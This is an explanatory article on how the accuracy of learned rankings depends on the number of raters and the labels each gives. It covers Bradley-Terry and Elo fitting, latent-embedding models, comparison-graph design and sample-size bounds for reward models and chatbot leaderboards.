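# How the accuracy of learned rankings depends on the number of raters and of labels per rater

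## Raters, labels and the two families of ranking methods

Preference learning turns choices between options into a ranking or a set of scores. A researcher shows someone two essays, two photographs or two chatbot answers, asks which is better, and repeats this until a statistical model can order the whole set. Psychologists have used this method since the 1920s. The same calculation now ranks chess players and chatbots, and trains reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that the better ones become more likely.

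Raters choose between items, and each recorded choice is a label. Labels cost money and require patience, so a study's planners must decide how many raters to recruit and how many labels to collect from each. The best choice depends partly on the ranking method. Pairwise-comparison methods estimate one order for everyone, while latent-embedding methods also place each rater in a learned space and can produce a different order for each person.

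### A small dataset and two ways to shrink it

Suppose three people judge five essays, A to E, and each makes three choices.

| Rater | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | B over C | A over D |
| 2 | C over D | D over E | B over E |
| 3 | E over A | D over B | C over A |

Raters 1 and 2 seem to have similar preferences, since all six of their choices fit the order A, B, C, D, E. Rater 3's choices all contradict that order.

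In this section, m is the number of raters, n is the number of labels each one gives, and N is the number of items. The symbols m and n follow *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025). Here m = 3, n = 3 and N = 5, and the total budget is m × n = 9 labels. K is the number of different people who judged the same item or the same pair. Nine of the ten possible pairs have one label each, so K = 1 for those pairs, and nobody compared C with E. K can be much smaller than m. For example, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports ten annotators for each test scenario, from a pool of 550. A rater who judges the same pair twice raises n but does not change K.

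This dataset can lose a third of its labels in two ways. If rater 3 drops out, the six remaining labels show no disagreement. If every rater instead stops after two choices, six labels also remain, but they come from all three raters, including two from rater 3.

At scale, equal totals hide larger differences. A budget of 1,200 labels buys three from each of 400 people, or 100 from each of twelve. Real projects sit near both ends. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WorldJen*, compared six video generators with 2,696 labels from seven annotators, about 385 apiece. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. That is fewer than three per user, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

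### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score sᵢ and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

An item has a 50% chance of winning a comparison when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. The formula has no term for the rater. If πᵢ = e^(sᵢ) is the "strength" of item i, its chance of beating item j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, credits the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and says Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. He fixes the scale by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that an item's strength is its odds of beating an average item.

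Fitting the model means finding the maximum-likelihood estimate, the scores that make the observed labels most probable. This is essentially logistic regression, as Mao (2018) notes in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, with +1 for one item and −1 for the other in each row of data. At the best fit, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Zermelo's procedure starts from guessed strengths and replaces each in turn with the item's wins divided by the sum of 1 / (πᵢ + πⱼ) over all its comparisons, repeating until the strengths stop changing. Newman's rearranged update reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

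The nine labels above give strengths of 2 for C, 1 for A, B and D, and ½ for E. C was compared with three items of strength 1, so it should win two-thirds of the time, and it won two of the three comparisons. The ranking is C first, A, B and D tied for second, and E last.

Without rater 3, there is no finite best fit. A never loses and E never wins, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's score rises and E's falls. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) restates the exact condition for a finite best fit, which is that the comparisons form a strongly connected graph. This means that however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Newman's remedy is a prior, a starting assumption about the scores, which in his version has the same effect as giving each item one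 imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a default value when few labels support it. With that prior, the labels from the two remaining raters give the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

If we keep all three raters but drop each one's third label, the graph stays connected and the fit gives the order D, E, C, A, B. Six labels are far too few to rank anything reliably, so this toy example exaggerates the effect. Still, the two ways of removing a third of the nine labels produce nearly opposite orders, and neither matches the order from all nine.

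The Elo system, devised for chess, starts every item at the same rating and processes the labels one at a time. After each label, it raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for less expected results. Because each update depends on the current ratings, processing the same labels in a different order gives different final ratings.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, show that each Elo update is a single gradient step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which explains why Elo seldom settles on the ratings that a full fit gives. Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, asked 56 students to judge which of two men looked stronger, using photographs of 82 men, and ran Elo on 100 orderings of the same labels. Ratings from different orderings correlated at between 0.86 and 0.95, and the ratings averaged over the orderings correlated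 at above 0.999 with the logarithms of the Bradley-Terry strengths. When Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, reshuffled 1,000 simulated results between two models, the ratings were least reliable where each model won about half the time. This instability comes from the Elo algorithm, so a full fit to the same labels removes it without adding raters.

### Giving each rater a vector

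To the Bradley-Terry model, rater 3 is noise around a common order. A latent-embedding method treats rater 3 as a person with other tastes. It gives item j a vector vⱼ of d numbers and rater h a vector w_h of the same length, and the rater's score for the item is their inner product:

s_h(j) = w_h · vⱼ = w_h1 vⱼ1 + … + w_hd vⱼd

The chance that rater h picks one item over another then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with these personal scores in place of common ones.

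If d = 2, for example, the first coordinate might capture brevity and the second detail. The method learns both sets of vectors from the labels, so nobody has to specify what the coordinates mean.

| Essay | Item vector | Score for rater 1, vector (0.8, 0.2) | Score for rater 3, vector (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
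| E | (0, 4) | 0.8 | 3.2 |

For example, rater 1's score for A is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. The two raters rank the five essays in opposite orders. If rater 2 has rater 1's vector, the model predicts the actual choice in all nine labels.

Recommender systems use the same idea. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) describes the standard set-up, which assigns a vector to each user and each item and computes a preference score from the user's vector and the item's vector. Barreto and colleagues apply this set-up to reward models, where a neural network computes the item vector from the text of a prompt and an answer. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, allow each rater's score to be any sufficiently smooth function of the item vector, with the inner product as the linear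 case. The matrix factorisation behind Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on the platform X, adds an intercept for each rater and each note.

The two-dimensional embedding has more unknowns than Bradley-Terry. For five essays, Bradley-Terry has four free scores, because adding a constant to all five scores changes none of its predictions. The embedding has ten numbers for the essays and six for the raters, which is too many for nine labels to determine.

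The two families also use labels differently. In a Bradley-Terry fit, every label helps estimate the common scores, whoever gave it. In an embedding model, any rater's labels help place the items, but once the items are placed, only a rater's own labels can show that rater's position. A rater who gives only one label is therefore still useful in a Bradley-Terry fit, but an embedding model can estimate little about that rater's position.

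### Two targets

A shared ranking is one order meant to represent the whole population, while an individual ranking is the order for one person. If two-thirds of a population had rater 1's vector and one-third had rater 3's, the average scores would run from 2.4 for A down to 1.6 for E. The shared ranking would be A, B, C, D, E, and it would be wrong about every pair for a third of the people, however many labels went into it. Barreto and colleagues make the same point with a question that splits users 51 to 49, where always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of them unhappy. Fan and colleagues therefore derive separate measures of uncertainty for the aggregated ranking and for each user's own.

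"Shared" also needs a definition, because the average of raters' scores and the average of their choices can favour different items. Suppose two raters score A two points above B, and a third scores A five points below B. The average score favours B by a third of a point, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the three raters would choose A about 59% of the time on average. Aiyer and Shao treat the average score (which they call utility) as the truth to recover, whereas a reward model that ignores who gave each label estimates the average choice.

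For individual rankings, it is easier to predict new choices by a rater who took part in training than by a held-out rater, none of whose labels were used to train the shared part of the model. An embedding method needs at least a few labels from a held-out rater before it can produce a ranking for that person.

### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is how closely a learned ranking agrees with the truth, or with held-out judgements used in its place. Stability is how closely rankings learned from different samples of the data agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. The same few measures of agreement can be used for both.

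Mao defines the Kendall tau distance as the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order, which is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. For N items, it ranges from 0 to N(N − 1)/2. The coefficient tau rescales this distance to run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The two cut-down datasets gave the orders A, B, C, D, E and D, E, C, A, B. They agree on two pairs, A–B and D–E, and disagree on the other eight, so tau = (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6.

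Spearman correlation compares positions instead, and squares the differences so that larger ones count for more. Four of the essays move three places and C keeps its position, which gives −0.8. With few items, either coefficient can reach its maximum by chance. Inbasekar and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 1.000 between their human ranking and an automatic judge's, with a p-value of 0.0014. Six items have only 720 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human one exactly with a probability of 1 in 720, or about 0.0014. They sensibly interpret the correlation as agreement on three tiers of quality.

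Top-k agreement measures only whether two rankings have the same k items at the top. In *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the goal is to recover that set. The two cut-down rankings have no essays in common in their top two and one in common in their top three.

When nobody knows the true order, researchers usually hide some labels and measure the share of them that the model predicts correctly. The model fitted to each rater's first two labels predicts one of the three hidden labels correctly, C over A, and the model fitted without rater 3 predicts none of that rater's three labels correctly.

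The highest possible share is below 100%, because people do not always repeat their own choices. Rater 1 scores A only 0.6 points above B and so picks A about 65% of the time. Even a model with rater 1's exact vector would mispredict about a third of such labels. This inconsistency is called within-rater variance, while the difference in taste between raters 1 and 3 is between-rater variance, which cannot be estimated by collecting more labels from rater 1 alone.

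### Stable and wrong

Split-half reliability, a common test of stability, divides the raters into two halves and compares the resulting rankings. Suppose a study recruits only people like raters 1 and 2. With enough labels, both halves produce the ranking A, B, C, D, E, and repeating the study a month later produces it again. If most of the population agrees with rater 3, this ranking is backwards, and more labels from the same group make it more repeatable but no more accurate.

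The effect is milder for chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of this variation must be sampling noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the age effect, because the shifts across ethnic groups, which had similar sample sizes, averaged only 1.3 places. A leaderboard built only from young raters could therefore be very stable and still rank several models wrongly for everyone else.

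Even with mixed recruitment, a pooled ranking can be unrepresentative if some people vote far more than others. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit weights labels equally, so someone who gives 300 labels has a hundred times the weight of someone who gives three. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that pooled rankings may therefore reflect the values of the more active or dominant groups.

Error bars may not reflect the problem either, depending on what the analyst resamples. Inbasekar and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling the 50 prompts 1,000 times while keeping the same seven annotators. The intervals therefore show how much the scores might change with other prompts, but not with other annotators. On average, the seven agreed with one another on only 66.9% of comparisons.

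## How many comparisons a single shared ranking needs in theory

The simplest theory assumes that the items have one true order and that each label reflects it with some chance of error, so it doesn't matter which rater gives a label. The theory therefore gives the total number of comparisons needed, m × n, but not how to divide them among raters.

### Error-free answers

Five essays have 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. An error-free answer about which of two essays is better can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q orders. A full ranking of N items therefore requires at least log₂(N!) answers. The minimum is 7 answers for five items (10 pairs), 22 for ten items (45 pairs), and 525 for 100 items (4,950 pairs).

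Ordinary sorting methods come close to this minimum. Binary insertion adds one item at a time to a sorted list, comparing the new item with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on. In the worst case, it takes 25 comparisons to sort ten items and 573 to sort 100. For large N, the number of comparisons grows as N log₂ N, so doubling the number of items slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons.

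So few comparisons are enough only with adaptive selection, which means choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Two items that are adjacent in the true order beat and lose to the same other items, so only a direct comparison can show which is higher. A list of pairs fixed in advance has to include every pair to guarantee the correct order, because any two items could be adjacent.

### Errors and close pairs

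Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever two items are compared. If each question is repeated and the majority answer taken, the number of repeats must grow with log N to keep all the decisions right at once, so the total is on the order of N log² N. Better algorithms need on the order of N log N answers, with a larger constant than when answers are error-free. An answer with a 10% error rate carries only 0.53 of a bit of information, so the lower bound on the number of answers rises by a factor of 1/0.53, or 1.88. For 100 items, it rises from 525 to about 990. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) closes the gap between this lower bound and an earlier upper bound of 6.21 × N log₂ N by improving both.

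However, a constant error rate describes preferences poorly, because it implies that the best item beats the second-best as often as it beats the worst. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two items with nearly equal scores is close to a coin toss, so such pairs take the most comparisons to order correctly.

If raters compare two items T times, and only with each other, the 95% interval for the better item's true win rate p is roughly its observed share of wins plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/T). When p is near one half, this margin is about 0.98/√T. For the interval to exclude 50%, the margin must be smaller than p − 0.5, so T must exceed (0.98 / (p − 0.5))².

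| True win rate | Lead in Bradley-Terry score | Comparisons for the interval to clear 50% | Comparisons for an 80% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.00 | 18 | 37 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 384 | 784 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 9,604 | 19,600 |

The third column assumes that the observed share of wins equals the true rate. The observed share will be lower in about half of all samples, so a study of that size has only an even chance of separating the items. A better chance requires about twice as many comparisons, as the last column shows.

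Halving the gap between a win rate and 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which item is better, so the closest neighbours determine how many a full ranking needs. If ten items are spaced evenly over two points of Bradley-Terry score, the top item beats the bottom one 88% of the time, and about seven direct comparisons are enough to separate them. Neighbours beat each other only 55.5% of the time, and each pair needs about 314 comparisons. If 100 items share the same two-point range, neighbours win 50.5% of the time and each pair needs more than 37,000. A study will establish which items belong near the top and which near the bottom long before it reaches that number. The same problem arises on leaderboards where many chatbots have almost equal scores.

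### Indirect comparisons and the graph of pairs

A Bradley-Terry model can rank two items that nobody has compared with each other. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 50% of its comparisons with C, the fitted model places A above B. This requires a path of comparisons between the two items. We can draw a graph with the items as points and a line joining every pair that someone has compared. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, adding a constant to every score in one piece changes none of the model's predictions for the compared pairs, so the labels don't determine how items in one piece rank against items in the other. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes a connected graph throughout, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls connection a necessary condition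 for a global ranking. The condition for a finite best fit, given earlier, is stricter because it also depends on which items won.

A connected comparison graph is enough only because the model specifies how win rates follow from scores. Suppose every answer has the same 10% error rate, and raters compare A and B only with a third item, C, that is worse than both. A and B will each beat C 90% of the time, so no number of repeats will show which of them is better. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that, without a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry, the error on many connected graphs stays above a fixed level.

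The shape of a connected graph also affects the error. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire of resistance 1. The effective resistance R between two items is small when many short routes join them. In a large and well-connected graph, the variance of the estimated difference between the two items' scores is about 4R if all the contests are nearly even. If two items have T direct comparisons and no other route between them, R is 1/T, so 4R is 4/T, which matches the table above.

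Here is what that approximation implies for ten items and a budget of 90 comparisons.

| Design | Comparisons per pair | Standard error for two items compared directly | Standard error for the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each item against the next | 10 on each of 9 pairs | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| Star, one item against all the others | 10 on each of 9 pairs | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| All pairs | 2 on each of 45 pairs | 0.63 | 0.63 |

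In the chain, errors accumulate over nine links, so the estimated gap between the two end items has a standard error three times that of the gap between neighbours. Spreading the same 90 comparisons over all pairs avoids this accumulation without making the estimated gaps between neighbours less precise.

Pooling comparisons across pairs greatly reduces the number needed when there are many items. Separating a 60–40 pair in isolation takes about 96 comparisons, so testing each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 items separately would take about 475,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 9,500 comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs give the same precision for every pair. Fewer are needed because the model has only N − 1 free scores for N items, whereas a table of separate win rates has N(N − 1)/2 entries. This advantage disappears if the model is wrong, for example when preferences are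 circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The algebraic connectivity, λ, measures how well connected the whole graph is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number of comparisons between each pair of items elsewhere. It is zero for a disconnected graph and small when few comparisons link one large group of items to the rest. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove that the largest error in any item's score is at most of the order of 1/√λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the range of the scores. Extra comparisons never reduce λ. The bound still holds if someone picks the extra pairs after seeing the first results, provided that the initial graph was well enough connected.

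Yang and Ma used real votes between 30 chatbots to test the effect of the comparison graph's shape. Two designs began with ten comparisons per chatbot against randomly chosen partners. The first then repeated comparisons within fixed groups of three chatbots, while the second kept adding random pairings among all 30. Both ended with 1,650 comparisons, 110 for every chatbot, but the median algebraic connectivity was 8 for the first and 95 for the second. The 1/√λ rule gives the second design an error bound about 3.5 times smaller, and its scores did come closer to reference scores from held-out votes.

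### Counting wins

Items can be ranked without fitting a model, by counting their wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study when this method recovers exactly the k items with the highest scores, where an item's score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the whole set. They assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that all outcomes are independent. They assume nothing about the win probabilities themselves, so their analysis also covers circular preferences.

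Let Δ be the difference in score between the items ranked k and k + 1, and let c be the average number of comparisons per item. Counting wins recovers the top k, with an error probability of at most 1/N¹⁴, whenever

Δ ≥ 8 × √(ln N / c).

If the gap Δ is below one-seventh of √(ln N / c), then for some sets of win probabilities every method fails at least one time in seven, even if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In both cases the number of comparisons needed scales with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that number. In this sense, counting is optimal up to constants.

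The constants in the two results are far apart, though. For 100 items and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 29,500 comparisons per item, more than 3,000 times the roughly nine below which the impossibility result rules out success. Accepting an error probability of 1/N², which is one in 10,000 here, cuts the guaranteed number to a quarter, but that is still much too high to plan with. The theorem shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but a planner needs a simulation or a pilot study to find the number itself.

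A coarse ranking needs fewer comparisons than an exact one. If up to h of the k chosen items may be wrong, the number needed depends on the gap in score between the items ranked k − h and k + h + 1. For a top ten with two mistakes allowed, this is the gap between the eighth and thirteenth items. If scores are evenly spaced, that gap is five times as wide as the one between the tenth and eleventh, and the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of 25. A complete ranking needs the most comparisons, because there must be enough to tell apart every pair of neighbouring items.

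Random pairing has its own minimum number of comparisons per item, because when c is below ½ ln N, at least √N items on average are never compared. For 100 items, this threshold is about 2.3 comparisons per item, which leaves around ten items with no labels.

### Growth with the number of items

Recovering the exact order of N items takes many more comparisons than estimating their scores accurately. Vojnovic and Yun (2016), in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, bound the mean squared error of the estimated scores. If every pair receives the same number of comparisons, a total of order N log N is enough to keep that error below a fixed level. When the N items share a fixed range of scores, the gaps between neighbours shrink as 1/N, and Shah and Wainwright's guarantee of an exact order then needs a total of order N³ log N.

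In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues found in a simulation that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as N log N, where N is the number of items. They drew the items' true ratings from a normal distribution, had simulated raters compare random pairs, computed Elo ratings and labelled each item as above or below average. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false "above average" labels, and plotted it against the number of comparisons for each value of N. When they divided the number of comparisons by N log N, the curves for different N coincided.

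They then repeated the analysis with 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which of two conversations showed more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 pairs, and each worker could do at most 50 of the 1,640 tasks. When smaller random samples of these labels were drawn from subsets of the conversations, the number of comparisons needed again grew as N log N. The test is weaker than the simulation because the reference labels came from the same 1,640 answers as the samples, and with at most 41 items it is hard to tell N log N from slightly faster or slower growth.

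The number of comparisons needed probably grew so slowly because the accuracy measure only requires sorting items into an upper and a lower half. As N grows, the share of items close to the dividing line stays about the same, so a fixed precision in the scores gives a fixed accuracy, and N log N comparisons are enough for that precision. The result therefore supports large studies that need broad categories or approximate scores, but it is no reason to expect a complete order from the same number of comparisons. Narimanzadeh and colleagues do not prove the growth rate analytically.

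### Items with known positions

Prior knowledge of how the items relate to one another can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that the items are ranked by their distance from one unknown point, such as a person's ideal. Each comparison then shows on which side of the boundary midway between the two items the unknown point lies.

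This geometry rules out most orders, so the number of possible rankings grows as N^(2d) instead of N!. For 100 items in two dimensions, about 12 million rankings are possible, so the minimum number of answers falls from 525 to 24.

Their algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked. A rater is needed only if the boundary for that pair cuts through the region where the ideal point could still be. Otherwise, earlier answers already determine the result. Once k items are in place, the chance that a given comparison still needs a rater is on the order of d/k². A new item has k possible comparisons, so it needs about d/k answers on average, and the total over all N items is on the order of d log N. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of answers.

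Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of this advantage. At least d boundaries enclose the small region that corresponds to the true ranking, and a random sample has to include the pair that defines each one. For 100 items in two dimensions, even a 50% chance of identifying the exact order requires about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. This result assumes error-free answers and exact recovery, so it does not show that random pairs are this inefficient for an approximate ranking, or how adaptive methods perform with real raters.

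Jamieson and Nowak also consider wrong answers. If each repeat of a question brings an independent answer, as when a different member of a group votes each time, a majority vote removes the errors and the total number of comparisons rises only to the order of d log² N. A single person, however, may give the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the question then cannot guarantee the exact order, and the algorithm must look for indirect evidence from items that seem to lie between the two in question. On human similarity judgements of 100 sounds, with a two-dimensional map, this version of the algorithm requested 14.5% of the pairs and ordered 31% of all pairs differently from the human data. The map itself, built from all the judgements, ordered 23% of pairs differently from them.

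### Raters who disagree

None of these formulas contains m or n separately, so 1,200 labels count the same whether they come from 400 people or from 12. This would be correct if all disagreement were random error, drawn independently for each label. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simulation, raters had lasting views of their own, but these varied independently around a common average for each item, so they tended to cancel out.

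Shah and Wainwright simulated a sharper conflict, in which one group of people had the reverse preferences of another. Ranking items by their number of wins still found the top quarter of 500 items in every trial, where the top quarter was defined by the average over both groups. Each comparison was drawn independently from the mixture, as if a new person had given every label, which is not the case when the same twelve people label repeatedly.

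*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) lets win probabilities differ between raters and chooses the order that agrees with as many of the observed comparisons as possible. Under suitable sampling, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls to zero as the number of raters grows. But this result requires a single global order in which, for each pair, every rater is more likely than not to pick the higher item, and rater 3 in the five-essay example breaks that condition.

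## What theory says when raters disagree

When people have lasting differences in taste, two labels from one person give less information about the population than one label from each of two people. The total number of labels is then not enough to determine the error, so m and n have to appear separately in the formulas.

### The error of a population average

Suppose a study wants to know how often a population prefers essay A to essay B. Rater h picks A with probability p_h, and the target is the average of p_h over everyone. Because raters are inconsistent, the share of A among rater h's n labels varies around p_h with variance p_h(1 − p_h)/n. The value of p_h also differs from person to person. For a rater drawn at random, the two sources of variation add up to V_within/n + V_between, where V_within is the average of p_h(1 − p_h) and V_between is the variance of p_h. Averaging over m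 independent raters divides the sum by m:

variance of the estimate = (V_within / n + V_between) / m

Extra labels per rater reduce only the first term, while extra raters reduce both. For example, V_within is about 0.20 and V_between about 0.05 in a population where half the people pick A 72% of the time and the other half pick it 28% of the time.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent labels |
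|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.026 | 357 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.072 | 48 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.071 | 50 |

The first three designs use 1,000 labels each. An analysis that treats all labels as independent would give each design a standard error of 0.016, which is 4.6 times too small for the ten-rater design. The formula also holds when each label concerns a different random pair, if the target is an average over pairs. V_within then includes variation between pairs.

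One label per rater is best only if recruiting people costs nothing. If recruiting a rater costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per rater is √(c × V_within / V_between). With the variances above and c = 25, this number is ten. A budget worth 3,500 labels pays for 100 raters with ten labels each, which gives a standard error of 0.026. The same money pays for 134 raters with one label each, or 28 raters with 100 labels each. Either choice gives a standard error of 0.043.

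### Measuring the two variances

The formula requires both variances, but ordinary preference data may not be enough to estimate them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what single anonymous labels can reveal. If A wins half of them, every rater may be choosing A with probability one half, which makes V_within 0.25 and V_between zero. Or half the raters may always choose A and the other half never choose it, which makes V_within zero and V_between 0.25. Both populations produce the same distribution of labels, so collecting more of them can't distinguish the two cases. Raters may also have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it, which a study can detect by letting them abstain.

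Asking the same people the same question twice separates the two variances. In the example above, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, while one rater contradicts an earlier answer 40% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates depends only on V_between. For labels coded 0 and 1, the gap is twice V_between, so a gap of 0.10 implies a V_between of 0.05. If 400 people answer twice, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.012, which is accurate enough for planning.

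This method assumes that a rater's second answer depends on the rater's tastes but not on the first answer. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make V_between look larger than it is.

### Barreto and colleagues' bounds

Barreto and colleagues apply the same decomposition to reward models. Their loss measures how badly a model predicts a label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Proposition 1 takes one fixed model and compares its average loss on the collected labels, L_S, with its expected loss over the whole population, L_D. With probability at least 1 − δ,

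|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is now the variance of the loss among one rater's labels, averaged over raters, and V_between is the variance of the raters' average losses. The term g depends on the required confidence and equals 3.7 for 95%. The proof treats each of the m raters' average losses as a single observation and applies Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent, bounded quantities. The bound therefore contains the same sum as the variance formula.

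When the number of raters, m, is large, the bound is close to √(2g(V_within/n + V_between)/m), so it falls towards zero as 1/√m for any number of labels per rater, n. With a fixed set of raters, more labels per rater shrink only the V_within/n term, and the bound approaches a floor of (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × V_between)].

With variances of 0.20 and 0.05 again, and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.044 for 1,000 raters giving one label each, 0.085 for 100 raters giving ten each, and 0.354 for ten raters giving 100 each. Unlimited labels from the ten raters would lower it only to 0.351.

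For a fixed budget of k = m × n labels, V_within/(mn) is constant, while V_between/m shrinks as m grows. The bound is therefore lowest with one label from each of k raters (n = 1, m = k). Barreto and colleagues suggest this design but acknowledge that it may not always be feasible.

However, this is an upper bound, and the design with the lowest upper bound may not have the lowest error. Part of the floor is also an artifact of the proof. If ten raters had identical preferences, unlimited labels from them would remove the error, but the bound would still be 0.25. The variance formula gives firmer support for one label per rater, because it is exact for an average.

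Proposition 2 covers training, in which an algorithm searches a class of models, C, for the one with the lowest loss on the collected labels. Call that model ĉ, and let c* be the model in the class with the lowest loss over the population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(ĉ) ≤ L_D(c*) + 2 × min over α of {(1 / 3m) × [g_α + √(g_α² + 18g_α m(V_within/n + V_between))] + 2α},

where g_α = ln(2|C_α|/δ). The variances now belong to the model in the class whose loss varies most. |C_α| measures the size of the class. It is the smallest number of models that leaves every model in C within α of one of them, in loss, on every possible label. A smaller α reduces the last term but raises |C_α|, and the minimum picks the best compromise.

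The size of the class C_α matters only through its logarithm, so a much larger class needs only moderately more data. Raising |C_α| from a million to a trillion increases g_α from 17.5 to 31.3 at 95% confidence, which raises the main term by about a third when there are many raters. The number of labels per rater appears only in V_within/n, so adding labels per rater does not remove the floor.

The other term, L_D(c*), shows what a personal model can gain. In the two-camp example, a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies raters 50% of the time, while a model that takes each rater's camp into account satisfies them 72% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, a personal model would gain nothing, and its larger class would weaken the guarantee.

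A model needs labels from a rater to learn which camp that rater belongs to. One label points to the right camp 72% of the time, and a model that relies on it satisfies the rater 60% of the time. With three labels, the model satisfies the rater 64% of the time. Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a held-out rater's vector as part of the model, using a set number of labels from that rater. These labels are in addition to the n in the bound, so the fact that the bound favours n = 1 does not mean that one label is enough to personalise a ranking.

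### Shared rankings that need more than one label

Even for a shared ranking, one label per rater is enough only if the target is the average choice. The average score can favour a different item. In the earlier example, two raters score A two points above B and a third scores A five points below B, so B has the higher average score even though most raters prefer A. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each rater must repeat a comparison before a study can rank items by average score.

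If each rater compares the same two items n times, the data determine only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a rater's probability of preferring the first item. A rater's score difference between the items is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can match on all n averages and still have opposite rankings by average score. The largest gap in average score for which this can happen shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only as ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two items' average scores.

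Not every estimator reaches that rate. If an analyst estimates each rater's score difference by maximum likelihood, restricts it to the possible range and averages the results, the restriction causes a bias that can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. One of Aiyer and Shao's corrections replaces each rater's estimate with H(w) − H(n − w), where w is the number of times A won out of n comparisons and H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w. A rater who picks A three times out of three then counts for 1.83, and one who picks it twice out of three counts for 0.5. This gives consistent raters more weight than their share of wins alone would.

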